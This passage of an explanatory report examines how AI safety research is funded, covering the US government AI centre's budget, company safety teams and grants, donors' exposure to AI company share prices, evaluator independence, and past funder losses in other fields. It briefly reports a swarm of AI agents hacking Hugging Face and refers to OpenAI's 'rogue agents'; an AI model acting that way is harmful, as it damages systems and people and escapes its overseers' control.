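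Sources give different figures for its budget. Congress allocated $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, while a presentation by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives $11 million. IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. The higher figures may include money from elsewhere in NIST.

The Trump administration has requested $28 million for NIST's AI centre for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). Congress has to approve that increase, and the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Congress sets the centre's budget every year, so its funding is less certain than that of a group with a three-year philanthropic grant. A bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security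 center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would probably make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

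The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. In June, after press reports that officials had ordered it to stop, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. The centre still wasn't publishing in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by then its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

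Outside researchers used the centre's published tests to compare models and to look for weaknesses in its methods. A government can take those tests away without cancelling any grants, even if the budget rises.

### Working inside an AI company

AI companies can offer safety researchers much higher pay, as well as access and influence that no philanthropist can match. Staff can run experiments on unreleased models and see how the company trained them, which even the British institute's researchers can't do. They may also be able to change a product before its release, rather than publish a paper that the company might not read.

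The company can withdraw all of these benefits at once. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it within days. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had become less of a priority than products.

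OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams and continued to do safety research, but its four-year promise had lasted less than a year in its original form. An outside grantee with a signed four-year award would normally have some legal protection, whereas an internal team has little recourse if its employer gives the team's computing power to someone else.

Another weakness is that a company can delay or block a paper that reveals trade secrets or embarrasses it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a paper about how to make a model produce dangerous instructions could help criminals. The British institute also keeps much of its research private. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company withheld a result for security or commercial reasons.

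### Company grants and fellowships

In December 2023 OpenAI launched a $10 million programme of Superalignment grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for living costs and half for computing and other research expenses. OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline, much faster than most public programmes.

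The Superalignment team closed three months after that deadline. Grantees who had already received their money could continue their projects, but the team most likely to support a renewal no longer existed. This weakness is common in company grants because they often depend on a particular team and its budget. OpenAI still pays for some outside research, now partly by contributing to the Alignment Project, an independent fund.

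Several companies can fund a programme together. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a few philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. A shared fund depends less on any one company's continued support, although its donors compete in the same industry. The fund is also small, having started with less than a third of the amount that Coefficient granted Redwood Research in November 2025.

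Anthropic's fellowship programme mainly supports newcomers to safety research. For its 2026 groups, Anthropic advertised a mentor and four months of funding at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, which comes to roughly $125,000 per person. This is a generous way to try the work, and many fellows have published papers. But four months of funding is little to base a career plan on, and successful fellows may well join Anthropic. This would give the field more trained researchers without necessarily strengthening organisations outside the AI companies.

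Some company support comes as credits for using AI models instead of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will work on AI and biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million, so the credits could be worth twice as much at list price. Credits can make otherwise unaffordable experiments possible, but they can't pay salaries, and they are useful only as long as the company offers suitable models on acceptable terms. A credit with a list price of £1 may also cost the company much less to provide.

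AI companies sometimes need the expertise of independent researchers. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two main groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Philanthropic donors had already paid to build that expertise. Such consulting can bring in money and access, but a group that relied on it would have to worry about offending its clients. FAR.AI caps its income from AI developers for this reason.

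### How the payers compare

| Payer | Speed | How long support lasts | Limits on independence | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Investigation usually takes one to three months | Often one to three years | One funder's judgement and its donors' limits | Refused renewal |
| Government grants | Often more than six months | Usually the length of a project | The call sets the topics | Cancelled call or programme, and in the US sometimes a cancelled grant |
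| Government institutes | Depends on hiring | Depends on yearly or multi-year budgets | Ministers set the mission and may restrict publication | Budget cut or reorganisation |
| Company grants and fellowships | Weeks to months | From a few months to a few years | The company usually chooses topics and recipients | No further rounds, or loss of access |
| Company safety teams | Depends on hiring | As long as the company wants the team | The company controls computing and publication | Closure or a change of priorities |

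Government money is more useful to a field that depends on one philanthropist than the table suggests. Public grants are slow, so they are unlikely to save a group that will run out of cash in two months, but a group that already has one can use it to survive the loss of another funder. Government budgets depend mostly on politics, while Coefficient's depends on one couple's wealth and views, so the same event is fairly unlikely to cut both at once. Company grants offer less protection because a fall in the value of AI companies could also hurt many of the field's private donors.

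Most public grants are also restricted to specific uses, so a grantee can't save much of the money for an emergency. A researcher might have a government grant that pays for two assistants but be unable to pay the office rent if the philanthropic grant that covered it ends.

Size is the more serious limitation. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, almost exactly what Coefficient gave Redwood alone in November 2025. If Coefficient cut its expected $1 billion of AI commitments by a tenth, the Alignment Project would have to grow to nearly four times that size to make up the difference. Its partners, several of which are AI companies or private donors, would have to provide most of the extra money.

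## Dependence on the share prices of AI companies

If public money can't replace a large private funder, the field needs more private donors. Many of the most likely donors own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. They could make the field much less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but their budgets would tend to rise and fall together. Some of their grantees would also be evaluating the companies that the donors' wealth came from.

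### What each donor holds

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the price had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The table values Anthropic shares at that closing price unless it gives another.

| Holder | AI shares | Value | Status |
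|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of about 1.69 billion shares | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | Pledged, revocable, mostly locked |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares | $74 billion | In a company-owned fund, with no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic staff | Pledged shares | About $21 billion | Pledged, mostly locked |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | Company shares | About $49 billion | Depends on staff gifts |
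| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130–222 billion | Owned by the foundation |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Undisclosed Anthropic stake | Billions of dollars | Given to an unnamed nonprofit |
| Jaan Tallinn | Undisclosed Anthropic stake | Unknown | Personal investment |

The co-founders' pledge is the largest Anthropic item and the least certain. Anthropic's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. The pledge's value also depends heavily on Anthropic's share price, and it roughly tripled in nine months although no founder promised a larger share. It was about $38 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and $79 billion at the private share price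 that Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used in October. At the offer price it was $112 billion.

Anthropic's founders have barely diversified, each selling about 1.4% of their shares in the IPO. Each sold about 3.38 million shares for $280 million and kept around 240 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*.

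Founders often keep their shares to keep control of the company, but Anthropic's founders don't need to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own together holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the jointly owned company votes.

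About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion at about $95 a share and that the match would add $53 billion. The table scales both figures to the later price. If an employee gives $1 million less, charities would therefore lose about $3.3 million on average. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg describes it as a large non-cash expense in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Anthropic already offers newer staff a smaller match and could presumably reduce it further for future staff.

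The Public Benefit Fund can grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in the share price above a baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. If the price reached $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of the company instead of 5%. Its value would then be 2.1 times as high (1.5 × 1.4), whereas a 50% fall in the price would only halve it.

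It is very unclear whether AI safety groups will get much of this. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for workers as its main example of what the fund could do, and says that Anthropic keeps its own safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that AI companies had not yet decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

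The OpenAI Foundation's stake is harder to value. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put it at 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion. But Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI said in March it was worth $852 billion, which would make a 26% stake worth about $222 billion. Olson's figure implies a valuation of about $500 billion, so it was probably out of date. New investors may also have reduced the foundation's share below 26%.

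Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, when Tallinn led its first large funding round. Neither stake's current size is public, and a US listing might not reveal it, because the listing document generally has to identify only large shareholders, directors and senior executives. Tallinn's giving has been volatile, and he has said that cryptocurrency prices and a shortage of cash he could readily give once held it back.

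### Promised, locked and paid

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). This lockup lasts up to 180 days, until about mid-May, but could end sooner after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. The founders' lockup lasts up to a year, with some shares eligible for release after about 180 days.

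Even then, the money may not reach a research group quickly. An employee might put shares into a donor-advised fund in May and ask an adviser to investigate possible grantees. If the investigation took three months and payment took another month, a grantee would get its money in September. The money could also stay in the fund for years, because the law doesn't require donor-advised funds to pay out a minimum amount each year.

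Some Anthropic staff already have cash, because the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. There seems to be no reliable public total for how much of that money they have given to AI safety.

The company's own announced gifts are small by comparison and mostly for other purposes. It has pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which the first $500,000 went to a food bank and other local charities. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. The $40 million it has given to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, funds political advocacy rather than research.

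The wait matters more when the promise is in shares, because their price can fall before they arrive. A promise of 100,000 Anthropic shares was worth $11.2 million when trading opened and $8.8 million by the close on 23 November. A group that had hired people based on the opening value would have been $2.4 million short after three days of trading, with months still to wait for the shares.

The field has received a large gift of a volatile asset before. In May 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, a huge holding of the joke cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. The coin's developers had sent him about half of the supply without asking. The institute valued the gift at about $665.8 million, more than the funders listed by Manifund gave in all of 2025.

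Shiba Inu's price fell by more than a third within a day of the news that Buterin was giving his tokens away. A recipient that had set its budget using the previous day's price would have had to cut it by the same proportion. The gift still gave the institute far more money than it had ever had, and it named its PhD fellowships in AI safety after Buterin. A gift of a volatile asset can be very good for a charity that treats it as a one-off and waits to see how much the asset sells for before budgeting the money.

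Anthropic has billions of dollars in revenue to support its share price, whereas Buterin's tokens were a memecoin with no revenue behind them. But the institute could start selling the tokens immediately, while Anthropic's staff can't sell their shares until their lockup ends, whatever happens to the price. If many of them, or the charities they support, then sell in the same few weeks, they could push the price down.

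### Where the $37–40 billion forecasts come from

The most common forecast is that AI wealth will add about $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. It comes from a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She added up the OpenAI Foundation's assets and what Anthropic's founders and staff were likely to give, and got about $370 billion. She then assumed that the donors would spend 10% a year, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*:

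$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving rounded this to "$40-ish billion" when he spoke to Smith, so both figures come from the same model.

The $370 billion figure still looks reasonable at November's prices. Excluding the Public Benefit Fund, the founders' pledge, the staff pledges with their match, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake total about $310 billion to $410 billion, depending on OpenAI's valuation.

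The 10% figure is much harder to defend. US law requires most private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and donors who hold shares personally don't have to give anything. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of its stake at either valuation.

| Assets | Yearly payout | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
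| $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion |
| $185 billion (share prices halve) | 5% | $9.3 billion |
| $370 billion | 1% | $3.7 billion |
| $740 billion (share prices double) | 13.5% | $100 billion |

Ransohoff thought giving could approach $100 billion if valuations rose and spending sped up. The last row shows the payout rate this would require if valuations doubled.

People who study donors disagree about how soon AI donors will give. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects them to feel unusual urgency, but told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Staff who believe that AI will transform the world within a few years have a reason to give sooner, but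 also a reason to keep their shares if they think the company is worth more than its current price.

These forecasts all cover more than AI safety. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, almost exactly what Manifund's 13 funders expected to give in 2026. At a 1% payout, the same 5% would be $185 million, about as much as five of the grants Redwood received in November 2025. Grantees have no good way to tell whether the new money will double the field's funding or hardly change it.

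Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, concluded that if much more money will be available next year, a donation now is worth more than one later. That is sensible for a donor, who loses little if the forecast is wrong, but a grantee that expands early has to keep paying the people it hired even if the money does not arrive.

### From a fall in shares to a cut in grants

A donor's exposure depends on how much of its wealth is in AI shares. Suppose that it gives away a fixed fraction *p* of its assets *A* each year, and that a fraction *w* of those assets is in AI shares. If these shares fall by a fraction *d* and nothing else changes, its giving goes from

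*p* × *A* to *p* × *A* × (1 − *w* × *d*)

Suppose a donor gives a fixed percentage of its assets each year and holds a fraction *w* of them in AI shares. If those shares fall by a fraction *d* and its other assets hold their value, its giving falls by *w* × *d*. For example, a donor with $10 billion that gives 5% a year would normally give $500 million. With 60% of its money in AI shares, a 50% fall in their price would cut its giving by 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, to $350 million.

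The values below are illustrative, because no major AI safety funder publishes its *w*.

| Fraction in AI shares (*w*) | Shares fall 20% | Shares fall 50% | Shares fall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6% less giving | 15% | 24% |
| 0.60 | 12% | 30% | 48% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 48% | 76% |

The bottom row is probably closest to the situation of an Anthropic founder or long-serving employee. The right-hand column shows the crash that Manifund's Austin Chen asked people about in October.

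A donor can move down this table without buying more shares. If shares in an AI company make up 5% of a portfolio and rise tenfold while everything else stays the same, they will make up about a third of it. Moskovitz's early investment could have had this effect on the couple's charitable assets, depending on how large it was and where it went. The couple may also be exposed through Meta, which spends heavily on AI and is the source of most of their fortune.

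Donors don't have to keep *p* fixed. The OpenAI Foundation could lose 80% of its wealth and still spend $1 billion a year, about 2–4% of what remained. Its giving may depend more on how quickly it can sell shares and choose grantees than on its wealth. A donor that already spends 10% a year would find it much harder to maintain its giving after the same fall. Donors also react to falls when they could afford to keep giving the same amount, as Open Philanthropy did in 2022, when it raised its standards for grants partly because of the stock market.

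The same calculation works for the whole field. Suppose that Coefficient supplies 60% of the money and has a *w* of 0.3, donors with AI fortunes supply 25% and have a *w* of 0.95, and everyone else supplies 15% and has no AI shares. An 80% crash would then cut the field's funding by

0.8 × (0.60 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 33%

If the new donors grow until they supply 60% of the money and Coefficient supplies 30%, the same crash would cut funding by 53%. The field would then depend less on Coefficient but be more vulnerable to a crash.

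That is still not a reason to refuse the money. If the new donors had first doubled the field's funding from $1.85 billion to $3.7 billion, a 53% cut would leave about $1.75 billion, slightly less than it had before. The damage would come from organisations that had doubled in size dismissing half their staff at the same time.

TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI systems just when the need for checks became more obvious. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall. If AI progress had stalled, safety research might be less urgent, and if investors had been too optimistic about profits, the need might be unchanged. High share prices also tend to accompany fast progress or wide use of AI, so donors with AI shares may have the most money when there is the most to do.

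### Why more donors may add little protection

The effective number of funders counts donors as separate even if they all lose money on the same day. A small change to the formula fixes this. If every funder's giving again has the same standard deviation σ, and every pair the same correlation *r*, the variance of the field's total funding is

σ² × [HHI + *r*(1 − HHI)]

The HHI term comes from each funder's own ups and downs. The other term comes from pairs of funders moving together, and its weight is 1 − HHI because the funders' shares add up to 1. With *n* equal and unrelated funders the variance would be σ²/*n*, so

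effective number of independent funders = 1 / [HHI + *r*(1 − HHI)]

When *r* is 0, this is just 1 divided by the HHI. When *r* is 1, it is 1, however many funders there are.

An HHI of 0.38 roughly fits the estimate that Coefficient supplies about 60% of the money in 2026. The second column of results is for a field with five equal funders, which has an HHI of 0.20. The correlations are illustrative.

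| Correlation (*r*) | HHI 0.38 | HHI 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, replacing today's concentration with five equal funders hardly helps, and no number of extra funders could raise the result above 1/0.8 = 1.25. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 at the same concentration would help much more. A modest donor whose money comes from farmland or a government budget can therefore protect better against a crash than a larger one who owns AI shares.

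Nobody can yet measure the real correlation. On 20 November Anthropic's shares fell during a wider sell-off in technology stocks, but on the next trading day they fell another 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose roughly 6%. Daily prices also matter less than whether donors become poorer in the same year. The assumption of equal volatility is wrong, since the fortune of a founder with nearly everything in one company is far more volatile than that of a foundation with a mixed portfolio. A proper estimate would require data on each donor's holdings.

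The formula also covers only money. Five donors with AI fortunes could still disagree about research, so a group that one of them rejected could apply to the other four. In a public discussion in July 2026, which Pollard quotes, Berger saw plenty of room for other organisations and didn't expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". A wider choice of funders would be a real improvement even if all their budgets depended on the same two companies.

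### Evaluators paid by people who own the company

Some of the groups these donors might support look for problems at AI companies. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders rely on such groups for checks they can't make themselves.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, and required that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that many Anthropic staff have friends in the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to possible reviewers. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

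METR has the strictest policy of the evaluators that Transformer asked about. It doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It says it usually applies much tighter limits and has turned down donations to protect its actual and perceived impartiality.

Taken literally, the policy would still let METR accept money from an ordinary Anthropic engineer. It also names people and companies but not grantmakers, so it's unclear whether METR would accept money from a pooled fund to which hundreds of Anthropic staff had contributed. If most of the field's grantmakers came to manage some money from Anthropic staff, few groups could easily refuse it.

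Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff when Transformer checked in March 2026. FAR.AI's 10% cap applies to income from the companies themselves. Transformer's publisher refuses donations from the companies and their employees, but it gets most of its money from Coefficient, so it also has an interest in this argument.

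Critics usually expect donors to influence the field gradually, rather than by ordering evaluators to be kind to Anthropic. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that staff who share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic will tend to choose similar charities without anyone coordinating them. Groups that help companies manage risk would grow, while those that want to stop AI development would stay small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Another critic warned that groups taking this money could come to look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders", even if their research was sound.

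The same essay considers the objection that Anthropic's thousands of employees (5,300, by Pollard's count) don't all agree. Employees of drug companies give to charities that criticise the industry, and some Anthropic staff may well fund the company's harshest critics. The essay answers that donors need to agree only enough to affect the total. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until the staff have made a lot of grants.

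The rejection of PauseAI US is also weak evidence of bias, because Coefficient may have had other reasons for it. Many funders are wary of protest groups, whatever shares they own. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the companies' rivalry. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and sharp critic of effective altruism, would be glad to see Anthropic staff spend their money improving their own industry, which they at least understand. But he also thinks that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

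Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further than most donors to reduce their own conflict of interest. They moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally when the company listed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz, who was once a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, also said on the day of the listing that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which an investor trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to say.

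The transfer means the couple won't personally profit from the shares, but the nonprofit that holds them will have more to give if Anthropic's share price rises. A spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it funds groups that evaluate Anthropic or whether it has sold any shares.

The Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November. A critical report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would take $1.4 billion off that total, more than the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. An evaluator's staff might hesitate to publish such a report even if they did not care about their own grant, because they might worry about how much money it would cost malaria charities.

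## Other fields that lost or replaced a main funder

Several older fields depended heavily on one or two funders and then had to manage without them. Nuclear security lost a large foundation that gave three years' notice. The Madoff fraud closed two foundations almost overnight, which left medical researchers and justice campaigners in much the same position as the FTX Future Fund's grantees. Artificial intelligence research lost government funding twice. Molecular biology moved from private to public funding with little trouble. American biomedicine struggled after its main funder's budget doubled and then stopped growing.

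### Nuclear security after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s, including policy research, arms control campaigns and training for young experts. In February 2021 it told its grantees by email that it was ending the programme.

People in the nuclear field often say it lost about half its private funding when MacArthur left. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts MacArthur's share at 32%. MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million a year in 2014–2020, and private funders gave about $47 million a year in total, according to data from the network of peace and security funders that Alexandra Toma ran. But three months later, in *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022), she and a colleague put MacArthur's share of the previous year's grants at nearly 60%.

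Both figures can be right, because other funders seem to have cut back first. The network's database recorded $83.7 million in nuclear grants for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, according to figures quoted in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site. Sixty per cent of $27.2 million is about $16 million, close to what MacArthur usually gave. That leaves about $11 million from everyone else, compared with $32 million in an average earlier year. Part of the fall may not be real, since the newest year in a grant database is often incomplete and a few big multi-year grants could have inflated the 2018 total. Still, the field probably became much more dependent on MacArthur without MacArthur increasing its grants.

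MacArthur ended the programme earlier than planned. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation of the programme, had found no "clear line of sight" to the results MacArthur wanted in the time available. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought this was the wrong test, since governments have been working on some of these problems since the 1960s. The programme had also lost its leader, Emma Belcher, who left in 2020 to run another funder. Some people in the field think nobody senior at MacArthur was left to defend it.

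The news came as a surprise, but MacArthur handled the exit carefully. It set aside about $30 million for three years of final grants, offered training in fundraising and management, and talked to other donors about the gaps it would leave, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. The largest part, $12.8 million, went to ten established organisations as flexible support. Another $5.5 million went to 13 groups that were bringing new people into the field.

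The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based mainly on interviews with 68 grantees, funders and experts, reports that all ten established organisations had tried to raise money elsewhere and nearly half had raised some. That is a modest result after three years, especially since the evaluators counted any amount as a success. Most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before.

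A few grantees also told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If that was common, MacArthur's exit undid some of the work its final grants were paying for. The evaluators didn't count departures, so it is impossible to say whether Toma was right to predict a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

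The damage to each organisation depended on how much of its budget MacArthur had supplied. John Tierney's Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expected to adjust fairly easily because MacArthur supplied too little of its income for the loss to threaten it. Toma's map of the field's grants showed other groups with hardly any major funders besides MacArthur.

Toma also saw some benefits in the exit. A sole funder can keep a weak organisation on "life-support" for years, never giving it enough to do its work well. Losing that funder may force such groups to merge or close, which could leave more money for better ones. But a group can also close because it was bad at fundraising or its work didn't interest the remaining funders.

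In mid-2022, Toma estimated that nuclear work would be short only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy expected to give about $10 million a year. Then FTX collapsed. Its Future Fund had made one of its largest grants partly for nuclear grantmaking and had planned to do more on war between great powers. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl (2023) therefore considered the outlook worse than it had been a year earlier. A field that is losing one funder can easily come to rely on another that is no more secure.

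Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, has funded nuclear work since 1983 and is now its largest private funder. In 2025 it formed a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens, which together committed about $10 million, according to Carnegie Corporation's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The members choose projects from a joint call for proposals and can split the cost. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, won $680,000 from Carnegie, Longview and at least one other funder.

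Carnegie Corporation's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists awards to 20 organisations. With the $3.2 million from three months earlier, the total is $11.4 million, less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. Carnegie was already a major funder in 2021, so much of this money isn't new. Five years after MacArthur's announcement, the field has a better system for sharing costs but has probably not replaced all the money it lost.

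### The foundations that Madoff's fraud closed

On 11 December 2008 the investment manager Bernard Madoff admitted that his business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Within days at least five foundations announced that they would close, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal's Wake* (2009). The Picower Foundation, which mainly supported medical research, had reported assets of nearly $1 billion. The JEHT Foundation gave $20–30 million a year and, along with George Soros, was one of the largest funders of criminal justice reform in the United States.

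JEHT was the more similar of the two to the FTX Future Fund. It depended on yearly gifts from Jeanne and Kenneth Levy-Church, a couple whose money Madoff managed. When that money disappeared, JEHT immediately stopped all grants and closed within about seven weeks. According to Youth Today, it told grantees that it couldn't pay grants it had already promised or the remaining years of multi-year grants. Its 24 employees lost their jobs.

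Picower's grantees had no more warning. Bruce Spiegelman, a cell biologist at Harvard, lost two years of funding at $300,000 a year for research on fat cells. The University of Pennsylvania lost money for projects on Parkinson's disease and diabetes. At MIT, the Picower Institute for Learning and Memory had expected $2 million in 2009, according to The Tech's *Madoff Collapse Wipes Out $2M Grant from Picower Foundation* (2009).

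The MIT institute survived because MIT provided an endowment and the institute's 11 laboratories also received large grants from the National Institutes of Health and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It also kept the building that Picower had helped pay for with a $50 million gift in 2002. But it lost the money for several of its riskiest projects, according to The Tech's *MIT Picower Institute Suffers From Madoff Losses* (2009). Picower had given $4 million for this kind of research seven months before the fraud came to light.

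Early-stage projects were the hardest to move to another funder. *Madoff Scam Hits Harvard Medical School* (The Harvard Crimson, 2008) describes a scientist who had used Picower money to study a possible function of fat cells when the idea was too preliminary for a federal grant. NIH had much more money than Picower but required more evidence. Ten months after the foundation closed, some of the Harvard grantees still had no replacement funding (The Harvard Crimson, 2009).

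The justice groups had fewer other funders to turn to. The Ford Foundation and Atlantic Philanthropies contacted some of JEHT's grantees, and other foundations made emergency grants for 2009. Many of the groups still planned for smaller long-term budgets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss*. JEHT's president, Robert Crane, expected the gap to be especially hard to fill in criminal justice and voting rights because few other funders worked on them. The recession made things worse. Human Rights First had already cut $800,000 from its budget when it lost its JEHT money.

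The Equal Justice Initiative, a nonprofit law firm in Alabama, had received about a quarter of its funding from JEHT. Woodruff (2009) reported in *Madoff scheme cuts funds for inmate program* that the initiative would probably have to cut back its challenges to life sentences for young teenagers. It managed to continue them, and in 2012 it won a Supreme Court ruling against mandatory life sentences without parole for anyone under 18. An organisation with a strong reputation and other donors was able to survive losing a quarter of its funding. Groups that depended more heavily on JEHT may have fared much worse, but they are harder to trace.

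Criminal justice reform eventually attracted new funders, including the foundation now called Arnold Ventures. American grantmakers gave the field $427 million from 2014 to 2018, or about $85 million a year. That is more than three times JEHT's total grants in 2006, some of which went to other causes. But funding was still concentrated. MacArthur, the largest funder in those years, gave 25% of the money and later decided to wind down its criminal justice programme too.

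Jeffry Picower, the founder of the Picower Foundation, withdrew billions of dollars more from Madoff's firm than he had invested, although early accounts presented the foundation simply as a victim of the fraud. In 2010 his widow agreed to return $7.2 billion. She later used some of the remaining fortune to start the JPB Foundation, which has again supported research at the MIT institute. MIT therefore recovered part of its lost funding from the same family, which other grantees of a failed funder cannot count on.

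### Two losses for artificial intelligence

AI research has gone through two periods of reduced funding, called AI winters. The archived encyclopaedia article *AI winter* dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, though some writers extend the second to 2000. Their causes are also not entirely clear.

One report is usually said to have ended AI research in Britain. The Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of academic science, helped pay for a large AI department at Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s it was worried about the results and asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who didn't work on AI, to review the field. He spent 39 days on the review. The SRC published his report in 1973 with comments from four researchers.

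Lighthill divided AI research into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a middle category that was supposed to connect the two, mostly by building robots. He saw value in the first two, despite some disappointments, and was most critical of the third. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) traces this judgment to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found that the SRC had steered the supposedly independent review from the beginning.

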